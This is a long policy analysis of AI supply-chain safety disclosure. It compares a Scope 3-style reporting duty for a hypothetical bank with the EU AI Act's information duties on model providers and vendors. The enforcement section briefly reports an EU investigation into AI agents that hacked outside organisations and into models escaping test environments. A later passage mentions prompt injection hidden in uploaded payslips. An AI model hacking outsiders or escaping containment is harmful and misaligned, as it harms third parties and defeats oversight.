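Few companies volunteer such facts now. For its 2025 review, Partnership on AI read the formal reports of 50 companies, half of them outside the technology industry. Ten mentioned risks or opportunities from upstream vendors' use of AI, and only three of those were non-technology companies. The reviewers counted borderline mentions and did not score for quality, so the number of companies that disclosed anything useful is probably lower.

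The other supporters do not go as far. Strauss and colleagues would have US listed companies add a section on AI to their annual reports, disclosing their reliance on outside model providers or on a single cloud firm. Companies would also have to report serious AI incidents as they happen, such as a model mispricing loans or a sudden loss of access to another firm's model. The bank would therefore have to disclose that it depends on a model maker, but not what it had learned about the model.

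Moreira Tomei and colleagues use "due diligence" to mean the checks investors make before putting money into a company. They want standard disclosures about how developers build and test models, with lighter demands on small firms. Buyers, insurers and investors would use these disclosures, but buyers would have no duty to publish anything about their suppliers. BSR advises deployers to report faults to the firm that built the product, train their staff and think about the effect on workers.

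### How a duty on the Scope 3 pattern would run

A legislature could combine these parts into a procedure much like the one lenders follow for their borrowers' emissions. The example below uses the bank again, with invented figures.

The law would first have to define which uses of AI it covers. Suppose the bank finds that it uses AI for 40 purposes, and the law covers any use that affects whether a person gets a loan, can use an account or gets a job. Three qualify. Software that screens loan applicants handles 120,000 decisions a year (60% of the total for the three), software that flags suspicious payments and can freeze an account handles 60,000 (30%), and software that ranks job applicants handles 20,000 (10%). The report would only count the other 37 uses, such as summarising meetings, without describing them. The precedent for surveying every use and then concentrating on the risky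 ones comes from the OECD, whose examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring and sorting CVs. The law would add a boundary that every bank must apply in the same way, an idea taken from emissions accounting.

The bank then lists the system behind each use, the model behind each system, the model's version and the firm that hosts it. It knows the three vendors from its contracts and has to ask them for the rest. The loan vendor names everything. The fraud vendor names the model maker but not the version, and the recruitment vendor will say only that it uses a leading language model. The OECD already wants developers to keep a register of their AI systems, and wants users to know which firms made theirs. Tracing each product to a particular model version would modestly extend this, and the last step of the procedure cannot work without it.

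Next the bank sends each vendor a fixed set of questions. Six would cover the main kinds of safety information:

- What tests has anyone run that bear on this use, and what were the results?
- What failures do you know of?
- Which uses do you forbid or advise against?
- Which safeguards have you built, and which have you left to customers?
- What serious incidents have you recorded in the past year?
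- How, and how far ahead, do you tell customers about a new version?

A vendor answers what it can and passes the remaining questions to its own suppliers, much as Abengoa's suppliers received templates to send further up. Buyers already send software vendors questionnaires, and two of the sources contain fixed lists for AI. These are the OECD's list, above, and a more practical one-page checklist that Bouzoukas proposes for company boards in CLS Blue Sky Blog. The checklist covers advance notice of updates, how quickly the company can return to the old version, who can see the logs, and whether the company has enough access to reproduce a failure without relying only on the supplier's explanation. Bouzoukas intends the answers for the board, not the public. The proposal here adds a legal duty to pass the questions on.

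Some suppliers will object that the answers are confidential. The OECD suggests they disclose them under a non-disclosure agreement or to a trusted industry body. A reporting duty could allow this, because the bank could read the answers privately and publish only a grade for them.

The grades show where each answer came from, on the model of PCAF's data quality scores.

| Grade | Source of the answer |
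|---|---|
| 1 (best) | The supplier, with a check by an independent party |
| 2 | The supplier, with its own results or records but no outside check |
| 3 | The bank's own tests |
| 4 | Material published for everyone, such as a model card or a safety rating |
| 5 (worst) | Nothing received, so the bank relies on a stated assumption |

Nobody appears to grade AI suppliers' answers this way in public, so this step is entirely an extension. The order of the grades is also debatable. Carbon accountants rank a borrower's own figure above a lender's estimate because the borrower can measure its own emissions. With AI, a bank's test on its own applicants might be better evidence than the vendor's results from somewhere else, so a legislature could reasonably swap grades 2 and 3.

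Where its suppliers' answers are incomplete, the bank has to fill the gap. It can run 2,000 old payments that it now knows were honest through the fraud software and count how many the software would have stopped. The OECD suggests that users run independent tests like this where they technically can. The contract for the recruitment software forbids testing, so the bank states a cautious assumption that the software ranks people with foreign qualifications too low.

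In emissions accounting, the bank would use an industry average here. No industry average exists for how often models misjudge job applicants, and using one would again let the worst suppliers conceal poor results by not replying. A cautious assumption gives a vendor with a decent product a reason to send its results, because not replying makes the product look worse. The assumption must also have consequences for the bank beyond reporting. A sensible rule would make the bank act as if it were true, in this case by having a recruiter read every application from someone with foreign qualifications. None of the sources goes this far. The OECD's fallback is outside assessments, which would earn a 4 on this scale.

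The bank's grades might then look like this:

| Question | Loan screening (60%) | Fraud alerts (30%) | Ranking job applicants (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Known failures | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Limits on use | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Safeguards | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Incidents | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Version changes | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| System's grade (middle value) | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The loan vendor sent evidence on five questions, and an outside laboratory had checked its tests. The model maker refused to answer about incidents. The fraud vendor pointed the bank to the model maker's public documents, which don't mention incidents, and the bank ran its own tests. The recruitment vendor never replied, and the bank could find only its published terms of use.

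Weighted by the share of decisions, the bank's score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.9. The law would have to specify how to combine a system's six grades into one, because using the worst grade instead of the middle one would give all three systems, and therefore the bank, a 5.

The bank publishes the score with the table, the list of systems and the names of suppliers that refused to answer. The score is modelled on lenders' financed emissions, and the OECD and Partnership on AI both support publishing AI risks in general terms. Publishing refusals has only a distant precedent, the OECD's idea that a company might explain why it stays with a difficult supplier. Suppliers would also fight this requirement hardest. Some contracts would forbid the bank to name suppliers that refused, so the law would have to override those contracts.

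Finally, the bank repeats this process when a model changes. Annual reporting is frequent enough for a steelworks's emissions, but a supplier can replace the model behind a product in an afternoon. Suppose the loan vendor switches models and sends no new answers. The loan software's grade then worsens to 5, and the bank's score worsens from 2.9 to 4.7. The vendor can restore the grade by sending new results, ideally prepared before the switch.

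The precedent for this step comes from Bouzoukas, who observes that ordinary vendor reviews assume the buyer controls when new versions arrive, which is often untrue when the model runs on the supplier's servers. Bouzoukas wants notice and testing before a change reaches customers, and thinks that within one business day of a significant change, management should be able to say what changed, whom it affected and which controls worked. Under Strauss and colleagues' scheme, a company would report a change of model only if it had a meaningful effect on the company's business or customers. That would keep the number of filings down, but the bank would find out that its evidence was out of date only after something had gone wrong.

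### What a reader of the bank's report would learn

The score of 2.9 describes the evidence, not the software, so a vendor could earn a 2 by honestly sending terrible test results. The rest of the report would be more useful. It would disclose that the bank uses AI to make or support 200,000 decisions a year about people's loans, accounts and jobs, information that many banks do not publish in any form. It would also show that suppliers answered 5 of the 18 questions, and that all 5 answers concerned the loan software.

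The incidents row is probably the most informative. None of the three systems' suppliers tells the bank about serious failures elsewhere, such as the model inventing income figures for another lender. This gap is hard to see in the score because the loan software did well on everything else. The bank also knows almost nothing about the recruitment software, but this has little effect on the score because that system handles only a tenth of the decisions.

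A rejected applicant would learn little about their own case, but would at least know that software had a part in decisions like theirs and which company supplied it. An investor could see how much of the bank's lending depends on one supplier. Strauss and colleagues want something close to this in annual reports, and they also propose machine-readable labels so that outsiders can compare companies.

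The bank's supervisor would probably benefit most from these reports, since every bank would file one with it. From a single report, it would learn that a model maker had refused to describe its incidents to one bank. By comparing thirty, it might find that the same firm had refused every bank and that two-thirds of the country's automated loan decisions rely on that firm, which no single bank could have worked out. The supervisor would then know which firm to question, but it might have no power to make that firm reply.

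## The case for placing the duty on model providers, as the EU AI Act does

If thirty banks' reports all lead their supervisor to one model maker that won't answer questions, the law could have placed the duty on the model maker from the start. The EU AI Act does roughly that by requiring companies that develop general-purpose models to document them for the authorities and for the firms that build on them. A bank has to rely on its vendor for that information.

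### Why start with the model maker

The model provider has already run many of the tests a bank would ask about, so in most cases it only has to write down the results and pass them on. It can also give every firm the same document, kept up to date, instead of answering each one separately. If 5,000 firms build on a model and each sends the six questions from the bank's questionnaire, the provider receives 30,000 questions, most of them with the same answers. A vendor with five employees, whose own letter might well have gone unanswered, would get the same document as a large bank.

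The model maker is also the only firm that can change the model. If the model misreads certain payslips, the vendor can reword its instructions to the model and the bank can have staff check the results, but neither can retrain the model. A duty on the bank reaches the model maker only indirectly, through the bank and any vendor in between.

Providers are also easier to supervise, because few companies train leading models and one specialist office can get to know them all. A duty on deployers would apply to every bank, employer and hospital that buys AI, and their supervisors mostly have other expertise.

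The European Commission defends the Act's rules for model makers in similar terms. It argues that model makers need to ensure that firms along the value chain understand the models, so that those firms can build them into products and meet their own legal duties.

This case has two weaknesses. A model maker has good reason to describe its own product favourably, so someone else must be able to check the description. It also doesn't know most of the uses its customers find, and a document written for 5,000 firms won't discuss one bank's payslips. The Act addresses the first weakness by letting the AI Office demand the full file and evaluate the model. It addresses the second by also requiring the vendor to test its finished product and the bank to monitor it in use.

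The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's text in July 2026, and many websites still show the 2024 wording. The regulation, which is separate from the Omnibus I Directive on sustainability reporting, rewrote parts of Articles 25 and 27 but left Articles 13, 26 and 53 unchanged.

### What the model maker has to hand over

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model maker must give the authorities its full technical documentation on request, and must give a shorter set of information to "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model into their products. A vendor is therefore entitled to this information before it commits to a model. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents for the authorities, and Annex XII lists those for vendors.

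| Information | Authorities, on request | Firms that build on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, rules on acceptable use, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, number of parameters, formats of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| How the model works with outside software, and the longest input it accepts | Not listed | Yes |
| Training data | In detail, including checks for bias | Type, origin and curation |
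| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Results of evaluations | Yes, with more detail for the most powerful models | Not listed |

The vendor learns what the model is for and how to connect it, but Annex XII doesn't entitle it to any test results. Article 53 goes further, requiring information that gives the vendor "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables it to comply with the Act. On a generous reading, this includes any failure serious enough to affect how the vendor designs its product, but on a narrow one, a sentence warning that accuracy varies between languages might be enough. The duty also doesn't override protections for trade secrets and confidential business information, which makes the narrow reading easier to defend.

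Most large model makers follow a voluntary Code of Practice when applying these rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines both sets of information in one file and marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The form has headings for general information, the model's properties, distribution and licences, use, the training process, data, computing power and energy, but none for known failures.

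The Code partly makes up for this by committing signatories to supply any further information a vendor needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. But the vendor has to know enough to ask, and the limits on confidential information still apply. The Code also encourages, but doesn't require, signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation.

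Annex XII fully covers only one of the bank's six questions, the one about uses the model maker forbids or advises against. Its general wording on limitations may also cover known failures. The model maker must keep its documentation up to date but doesn't have to give advance notice of a new version. Makers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to the authorities, so the vendor may never hear of them. Annex XII doesn't require the model maker to tell the vendor about tests or safeguards.

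The bank gets neither set of documents, because it doesn't integrate a model into a product of its own. The drafters assumed that such a firm would learn what it needs from the vendor. That makes sense for a small business with no technical staff, but less so for a bank with its own model-testing department, which could probably use the model maker's documents better than many vendors could.

Some model makers don't have to prepare either set of documents. Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence with their parameters made public, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) adds that makers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. A vendor whose product runs on an older model may have to wait until then for the documents.

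### When one supplier has to help another

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as the bank's loan software, and any third party that supplies part of it to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

The 2024 version of this rule listed AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The Omnibus added AI models, so a model maker can no longer argue that the list leaves it out. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* described the change as extending cooperation duties to the makers of general-purpose models. The rule probably binds the cloud firm too, since Schnurr reads it as covering suppliers of inputs generally.

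The Act requires an agreement but leaves most of its terms to the two firms, and the vendor usually needs the model more than the model maker needs the vendor. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms to help weaker parties. Oddly, the sentence that allows this lists tools, services, components and processes but not models.

Under *Article 25*, a deployer such as the bank becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system that isn't high-risk to a high-risk use, for example by scoring applicants with a general-purpose assistant. In the first case, its contract with the vendor can allocate the duties differently. As a provider, the bank would need its own risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the Act's requirements.

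Changing a model has milder consequences than changing a system. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model (trains it further on its own examples) becomes the model's provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's rough test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

When a deployer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that status for that particular system and must help its replacement. The Omnibus spelled out what this help includes, where relevant:

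- technical documentation good enough to assess whether the system complies
- known limitations and failure modes
- technical access, including for testing and validation.

This is the clearest right to safety information in the Act, but it doesn't benefit the ordinary buyer. A bank can demand a list of a general assistant's known failures if it turns the assistant into a loan scorer, but not if it buys software designed for loans. Even the vendor of that software has only a vaguer right to whatever "necessary information" the written agreement specifies.

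However, the assistant's maker can easily avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use would probably be enough. A bank that scored applicants with the assistant anyway would have a provider's duties without a right to the facts it needed to fulfil them. This may be a useful deterrent, but it also means that the model makers most worried about high-risk uses have to disclose least when such uses happen.

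The rule on written agreements has a different exemption, for people who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who maintains a software library therefore doesn't need an agreement with the vendor. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so a company that releases one openly may not have to document it under Article 53 but may still need a written agreement with every vendor that puts it in a high-risk product. It's unclear how this would work for a vendor that only downloaded the model, since the two firms may never have been in contact.

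Trade secrets also limit Article 25, but the drafting is untidy. The clause that protects them covers the duty to help a new provider and the rule on product manufacturers, which contains no duty to share information. It doesn't cover the written agreements, though according to the Act's introductory recitals, suppliers needn't compromise their trade secrets in those either, and a model maker would presumably insist on that anyway.

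The Omnibus also made breaches of these two duties punishable by fines of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies). The new wording refers to "providers and operators". A model maker is a provider under the Act, but a cloud or data-labelling firm may be neither, so it could be required to sign an agreement and face no fine under this clause for refusing.

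No part of Article 25 applies until 2 December 2027, when it takes effect for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. It takes effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the vendor starts selling its loan software in November 2027 and doesn't change the design significantly, the bank could use it for years without having any of these rights. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, but the Omnibus leaves this unclear.

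### Following one known failure to the bank

Suppose the model maker's tests show that its model misreads the monthly income on 2% of German payslips and 11% of Greek ones (these figures are invented). The bank has many Greek customers, and the high-risk rules now apply to its loan software.

The model maker puts the result in its technical documentation, which the AI Office can see on request. The vendor receives the shorter set of information, which might include the 11% or might equally contain only a warning that performance is lower in some languages and that customers should run their own tests. If it gets only the warning, a careful vendor asks for the figures, relying on the Code of Practice or its written agreement, but a less careful one does not.

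The vendor has another chance to find the problem, because it has to test its own product for accuracy. Whether it succeeds depends on how many Greek payslips are in its test data. This second check is a strength of the Act's design, because the vendor can find a failure that the model maker conceals or never discovered.

Article 13 then requires the vendor to tell the bank, in the instructions for use, how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could reduce its accuracy or create risks to people's rights. Where appropriate, the vendor must also describe how the system performs for particular groups. So if the vendor knows about the Greek payslips, it should tell the bank. But it doesn't have to name the model, pass on the model maker's test report or explain that the fault lies in the model. It could tell the bank only that staff should check foreign-language documents by hand.

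Article 26 requires the bank to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. A bank meets the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. If loan officers start finding wrong incomes and the bank has reason to think that the system puts people's rights at risk, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and stop using the system. The vendor has no general duty to tell the model maker unless their agreement requires it, although only the model maker can repair the model.

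Under Article 27, a bank that uses AI for credit scoring must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system. The bank must identify the groups likely to be affected and the harms they face, taking account of the vendor's instructions. Here the bank would write that applicants with Greek payslips may look poorer than they are, and describe how it guards against this. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire template for these assessments, and lets the bank refer to parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

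The bank sends the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank's credit scoring is normally its financial supervisor. The bank doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to the model maker. A rejected applicant must be told that the bank uses a high-risk AI system and can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision, but has no right to see the assessment or the model maker's tests. The 11% figure has probably disappeared by then anyway, replaced by a warning about languages in the vendor's file, an instruction to check documents in the bank's file, and a sentence or two in the assessment.

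The vendor does have to enter its system in a public EU database, along with the instructions for use. A Greek applicant who knew the name of the software could look up what the vendor had told its customers. But private deployers don't register there, so the applicant couldn't use the database to find out which software the bank uses.

The supervisor, by contrast, can trace the fact up the chain. If it is investigating the loan software and can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office must then pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. A duty on deployers alone wouldn't give the supervisor this option, though the Act requires it to open an investigation first.

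### A right to information or a duty to report

Under Scope 3 rules, a carmaker must report the emissions of the steelworks that supply it, but generally has no legal right to their data. The AI Act does give a vendor a legal right to information about the model, but doesn't require it to report what it learned or failed to learn.

The difference is clearest when a supplier sends nothing. The carmaker uses an estimate instead, and readers can see roughly how much of its report is estimated. The vendor can't substitute an average for a missing test result. It can complain, find another model or do more testing itself. If it does none of these, nobody outside the two firms is likely to notice. But the model maker may be breaking the law by staying silent, whereas the steelworks breaks no Scope 3 rule.

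A Scope 3 report is supposed to account for all of a company's purchases, however roughly, while the Act's strongest rights exist only for high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses is also narrower than many people would expect. Of the three systems in the bank's imaginary report, the list includes the ones that screen loans and rank job applicants. It doesn't include the software that flags suspicious payments, even when that software can freeze a customer's account, because the Act expressly leaves out fraud detection.

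The Act makes little information public. The vendor has an entry in the database, and Article 53 requires every maker of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is open-source. An investor could not learn from these summaries how many of a bank's loan decisions depend on one supplier.

A legislature that wanted duties on both providers and deployers could combine them fairly simply, by adding deployers of high-risk systems to the firms entitled to information under Article 53 and requiring those deployers to publish a report. The confidentiality rules would be the hard part. A model maker that shares test results with a vendor under a promise of secrecy would be much more guarded if the results could end up in a bank's annual report. Publishing grades for suppliers' answers instead of the answers themselves would reduce that problem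 but not remove it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover and have a model withdrawn. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogues with model makers as the AI Office's preferred first step, with the formal powers kept for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

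The AI Office used one of them within three weeks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler found them less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission's requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the Euractiv report, the Commission asked how companies prevent the theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice and how they monitor use after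 release. It also sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. These are sensible priorities for a new regulator, but neither report mentions a question about what model makers tell the firms that build on their models.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says the AI Office questioned the two companies after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. This supports placing the duty on model makers and backing it with a strong regulator, because companies that volunteer too little to an office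 that can fine them 3% of their turnover are unlikely to volunteer more to a deployer such as a bank.

The reported steps are all requests for information, not fines or findings of a breach, so it's too early to tell whether the duties work.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) may be more relevant to vendors. It lets a firm that builds on a model report the model's maker for breaching its duties, including the duty to provide information. The complainant must identify itself, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give reasons for the complaint. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but a vendor might still hesitate to report a company it can't do business without.

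The bank can't use this channel for its loan software, because it isn't a downstream provider. Another channel, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, is open to any person or organisation, but it excludes complaints about the duties of model makers. It also covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself, mainly those whose maker also built the underlying model. If the bank thinks the model maker is telling the vendor too little, it can press the vendor to complain or raise the matter with its own supervisor.

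How much a vendor can demand also depends on guidance that the Commission has not finalised. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced in January that the Commission would develop a series of guidelines that year. A copy of the plan, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on what counts as a substantial modification. In July the Omnibus required the Commission's guidelines to cover deployers' duties under Article 26 as well as Article 25. Progress on related guidelines has been slow. The draft on which systems count as high-risk was open for comment until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

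Technical standards are further behind. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for high-risk systems and published one standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the law, unlike those that follow only the Code of Practice. Until there is a standard, a vendor and a model maker who disagree about what "a good understanding" requires can do little to settle the dispute except file a complaint.

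### Should model makers also disclose their customers?

Article 53 requires model providers to describe the kinds of product their models suit, but not to disclose which firms use them. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* argues that providers should have to disclose this too. It starts from the premise that researchers still understand little about how development decisions lead to unfair treatment of the people a model is later used on. It recommends that providers study this themselves, or at least release enough information for outside researchers to do so.

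The proposal would fill a gap in the Act. If the AI Office learned about the Greek payslips, it would want to know which lenders, landlords and benefit offices were at risk, and the model maker's technical documentation wouldn't list them. A customer list would also show how heavily a country's banks depend on one model, without thirty banks having to report it separately.

A model maker could list only the customers it knows about. The bank wouldn't appear, because it deals with the vendor, and the vendor might be missing too if it reaches the model through a cloud firm. For the list to include the bank, the cloud firm and the vendor would each have to add their own customers, which would be a cascading duty in the opposite direction.

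Companies would object that customer lists are commercially valuable. Disclosure also raises a security objection, since a fraudster who knows which model a bank uses can practise hiding instructions in payslips before applying for a loan. Giving the lists only to the AI Office and national supervisors would largely answer both objections, but the outside researchers whom the paper wants to help would not have access to them.

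## The case for holding each firm only to what it controls

Some argue that each firm should have duties only for its own part of the work, with information passing between firms through their existing contracts. A bank would not have to report on its supplier's model, and a model maker would not have to list its customers' customers, because neither can see what it would be reporting on. A software trade association and a think tank with technology companies among its members have made this case most fully, and many of those companies would have far fewer questions to answer under it. But the case also rests on the practical argument that a duty achieves little if the firm that bears it can't carry it out.

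### What each firm can see

BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* sorts firms into developers, which make AI models or complete systems; integrators, which build another firm's model into an application; and deployers, which use the result. In the lending example, the model maker is a developer, the vendor is an integrator and the bank is a deployer. Developers know how they made the model, and deployers know how they use it. An integrator knows what it changed, but cannot directly see the model's early development or its later use.

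BSA concludes that the law should give each company duties it can carry out with the knowledge it has in its role. The bank would monitor its loan decisions and arrange human oversight, the vendor would answer for the changes it makes, and the model maker would describe the model. The bank would not have to answer for the model's training, which it could only guess about.

BSA cites privacy law as a precedent, since it distinguishes controllers (firms that decide how and why to process personal data) from processors (firms that handle the data on a controller's instructions). The precedent supports BSA's case less than BSA suggests. EU data protection law gives the two roles different duties, but it also requires processors to give controllers the information needed to show compliance and to place the same duties on any subcontractor. TheTFlow-down requirement is a contract term that a supplier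 must repeat in its own suppliers' contracts. BSA's short paper describes no such exchange of information between its three roles.

The argument for holding each firm only to what it controls also leaves open what counts as control. Scope 3 accounting is based on influence rather than control. A bank that uses a vendor's model doesn't control the model, but it does control which vendor it hires and whether it renews the contract. BSA itself says that deployers decide when and how to use an AI product, and a bank can't decide that well without learning something about what it is buying.

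### Asking every supplier or only the next one

Schnurr asks how the information would get from one firm to another, a question BSA leaves out. He starts from the written agreement that Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and compares two routes. In the bilateral route, the loan software's vendor deals separately with every firm whose work goes into its product. In the chain-based route, each firm deals only with its immediate neighbours. The vendor asks the cloud firm, the cloud firm asks the model maker, and the answer returns through the cloud firm.

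Article 25 seems to favour the bilateral route, because it mentions only agreements between the provider and its suppliers. Schnurr tests that route on three cases and finds that it fails.

The simplest case is a model inside another firm's general-purpose product, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which has used OpenAI's GPT model. A vendor that builds recruitment software on top of Copilot has a contract with Microsoft but perhaps none with OpenAI, which may not know that the vendor exists. Even Microsoft may lack full information about the model. To get that information through a bilateral agreement with OpenAI, the vendor would have to negotiate with a firm it may never have dealt with.

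A vendor might rent a model through a cloud firm, train it further on examples bought from a data company, and have it look up documents each time it answers. The product's risks then depend on the cloud firm, the model maker, the data company and whoever supplies the documents. The extra training might happen once, but the documents might change every day, so an agreement that accurately describes them in January could be wrong by February.

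The hardest case involves AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often by using other software. Schnurr's example is a financial adviser made up of several agents that separately analyse data, study trades, execute orders and evaluate risk, each running on its own model. The system also calls outside services, such as search engines, while it works. Because it connects to a service only when it makes the call, the vendor can hardly sign an agreement with the service's provider beforehand, and the search engine's owner may never learn that its results influenced a decision about someone's savings.

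The chain-based route needs far fewer agreements. Suppose 200 vendors use the same cloud firm, which relies on 15 suppliers (the figures are invented). If every vendor signs an agreement with the cloud firm and each of its suppliers, that makes 16 agreements per vendor, or 3,200 in total. If each firm deals only with its direct suppliers, the vendors sign one agreement each and the cloud firm signs 15, for a total of 215. Schnurr adds that firms know their neighbours in the chain best, so the chain can adapt quickly when a supplier changes, and that firms are more likely to cooperate where they already do business.

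The upper part of the chain has little legal basis, though. Article 25 specifies almost nothing about what a model maker owes a cloud firm, and Schnurr accepts that this part would rely on the contracts between them until regulators issue guidance. The chain also doesn't solve the case of the search engine, since a service that an agent finds while running may have no contract with anyone about the product.

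### Which suppliers must answer, and which questions

Schnurr would exempt the search engine by limiting Article 25 duties to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, Schnurr argues, requirements meant for a few sensitive uses would spread across the market for digital services to firms that never expected their products to be used in a loan decision.

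Suppliers could also stay outside the rule by excluding high-risk uses in their terms. This wouldn't work if they had marketed the product for high-risk uses, or if the circumstances showed that they knew about the use and had accepted it. Once a supplier is covered, the two firms can negotiate the details of their cooperation but can't agree to drop it.

The vendor would have to tie each request to a particular duty it has under the Act, and the supplier could decline anything else or ask the vendor to justify the request. Schnurr suggests that the more an input affects the product's risks, the more a vendor should be able to ask about it. The loan vendor could then ask a great deal about the model and very little about the service that stores its backups.

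Within those limits, Schnurr's list of what suppliers might share is broad. It includes the risks they have found and the measures they have taken, the scope and methods of their tests, average performance and how it varies between settings, events that could worsen performance, security weaknesses, and updates. It also includes serious incidents, even those in other firms' products. If the model had invented income figures for another lender, the vendor might learn of it this way.

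That list includes, in some form, all six of the bank's questions from the imagined reporting duty, while the minimum information the Act entitles vendors to fully covers only one. But Schnurr offers the list as a first proposal for what suppliers "may" provide, and the answers would go to the vendor, not the bank.

### Secrecy, and who makes the first move

Suppliers usually object that the answers are secret, because competitors or attackers could use them. Schnurr suggests sorting the information by sensitivity and sending it through different channels.

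| Channel | What would go through it |
|---|---|
| Public documents | The product's purpose, main functions and general way of working, with the version they describe |
| Direct exchange between two firms, under a confidentiality agreement | Performance, test procedures and answers about a particular use |
| A regulator or a trusted third party | Internal procedures, sources of data and security weaknesses |

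Tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in an uploaded document) show why firms might need an independent laboratory to vouch for a model. If the model maker published how often each kind of attack succeeds, it would help fraudsters. If it sent the figures to thousands of vendors under confidentiality agreements, somebody would probably leak them. A laboratory could instead read the results and confirm to each vendor that the model meets an agreed standard, though vendors wouldn't learn from this which attacks to guard against.

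Article 25 provides no separate legal basis for this channel. Schnurr thinks firms could use their contracts to make a laboratory the go-between, because the assurance would still reach the vendor. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the vendor is a bigger step, because the supplier would then owe its duty to someone else, and it would need official guidance on when that counts as compliance.

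Who starts the exchange also matters. Schnurr borrows a distinction from Allison and colleagues between a push, in which the supplier sends information unasked, and a pull, in which the customer requests it. Version changes call for a push, because a vendor can't ask about an update it hasn't heard of. The imaginary failure on Greek payslips calls for a pull, because the model maker doesn't know that this vendor's customers include a bank with many Greek applicants. Schnurr wants contracts to provide for both.

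Nearly all emissions questionnaires rely on customers asking suppliers for information, which suits annual reporting. An AI duty copied from Scope 3 would also need suppliers to notify customers, without being asked, when a model changes during the year. Each supplier would have to keep an up-to-date list of customers to warn, and every firm in the middle of a chain would have to forward warnings promptly. For incidents, Schnurr also suggests a shared industry database, like those in aviation and cybersecurity, which would reach everyone at once.

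### What the questions cost

Answering information requests is expensive even when nothing is secret. Schnurr warns that a supplier with many customers could receive a flood of broad or speculative requests, which would delay its answers to the important ones. Worse, suppliers that find the duties uncertain or excessive might refuse to sell to makers of high-risk products, including very beneficial ones such as some medical products. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is or how much answering the requests would cost.

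The EU's sustainability rules have already made large companies report on their value chains. The Omnibus I Directive, *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), refers to evidence that firms in those chains, including small ones, were receiving disproportionate requests for information, even though the law already limited what large companies could ask. The directive therefore gives smaller firms stronger protection under two laws.

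Under the reporting law, a supplier that averaged no more than 1,000 employees in the previous financial year can refuse to give a reporting company more information than a voluntary reporting standard for smaller firms covers. A contract clause demanding more isn't binding. If the reporting company asks for more, it must say which questions go beyond the standard and that the supplier may decline them. It can accept the supplier's statement of its size unless the statement is obviously wrong. It complies with the law if it publishes the necessary value chain information without the extra details, using estimates where appropriate.

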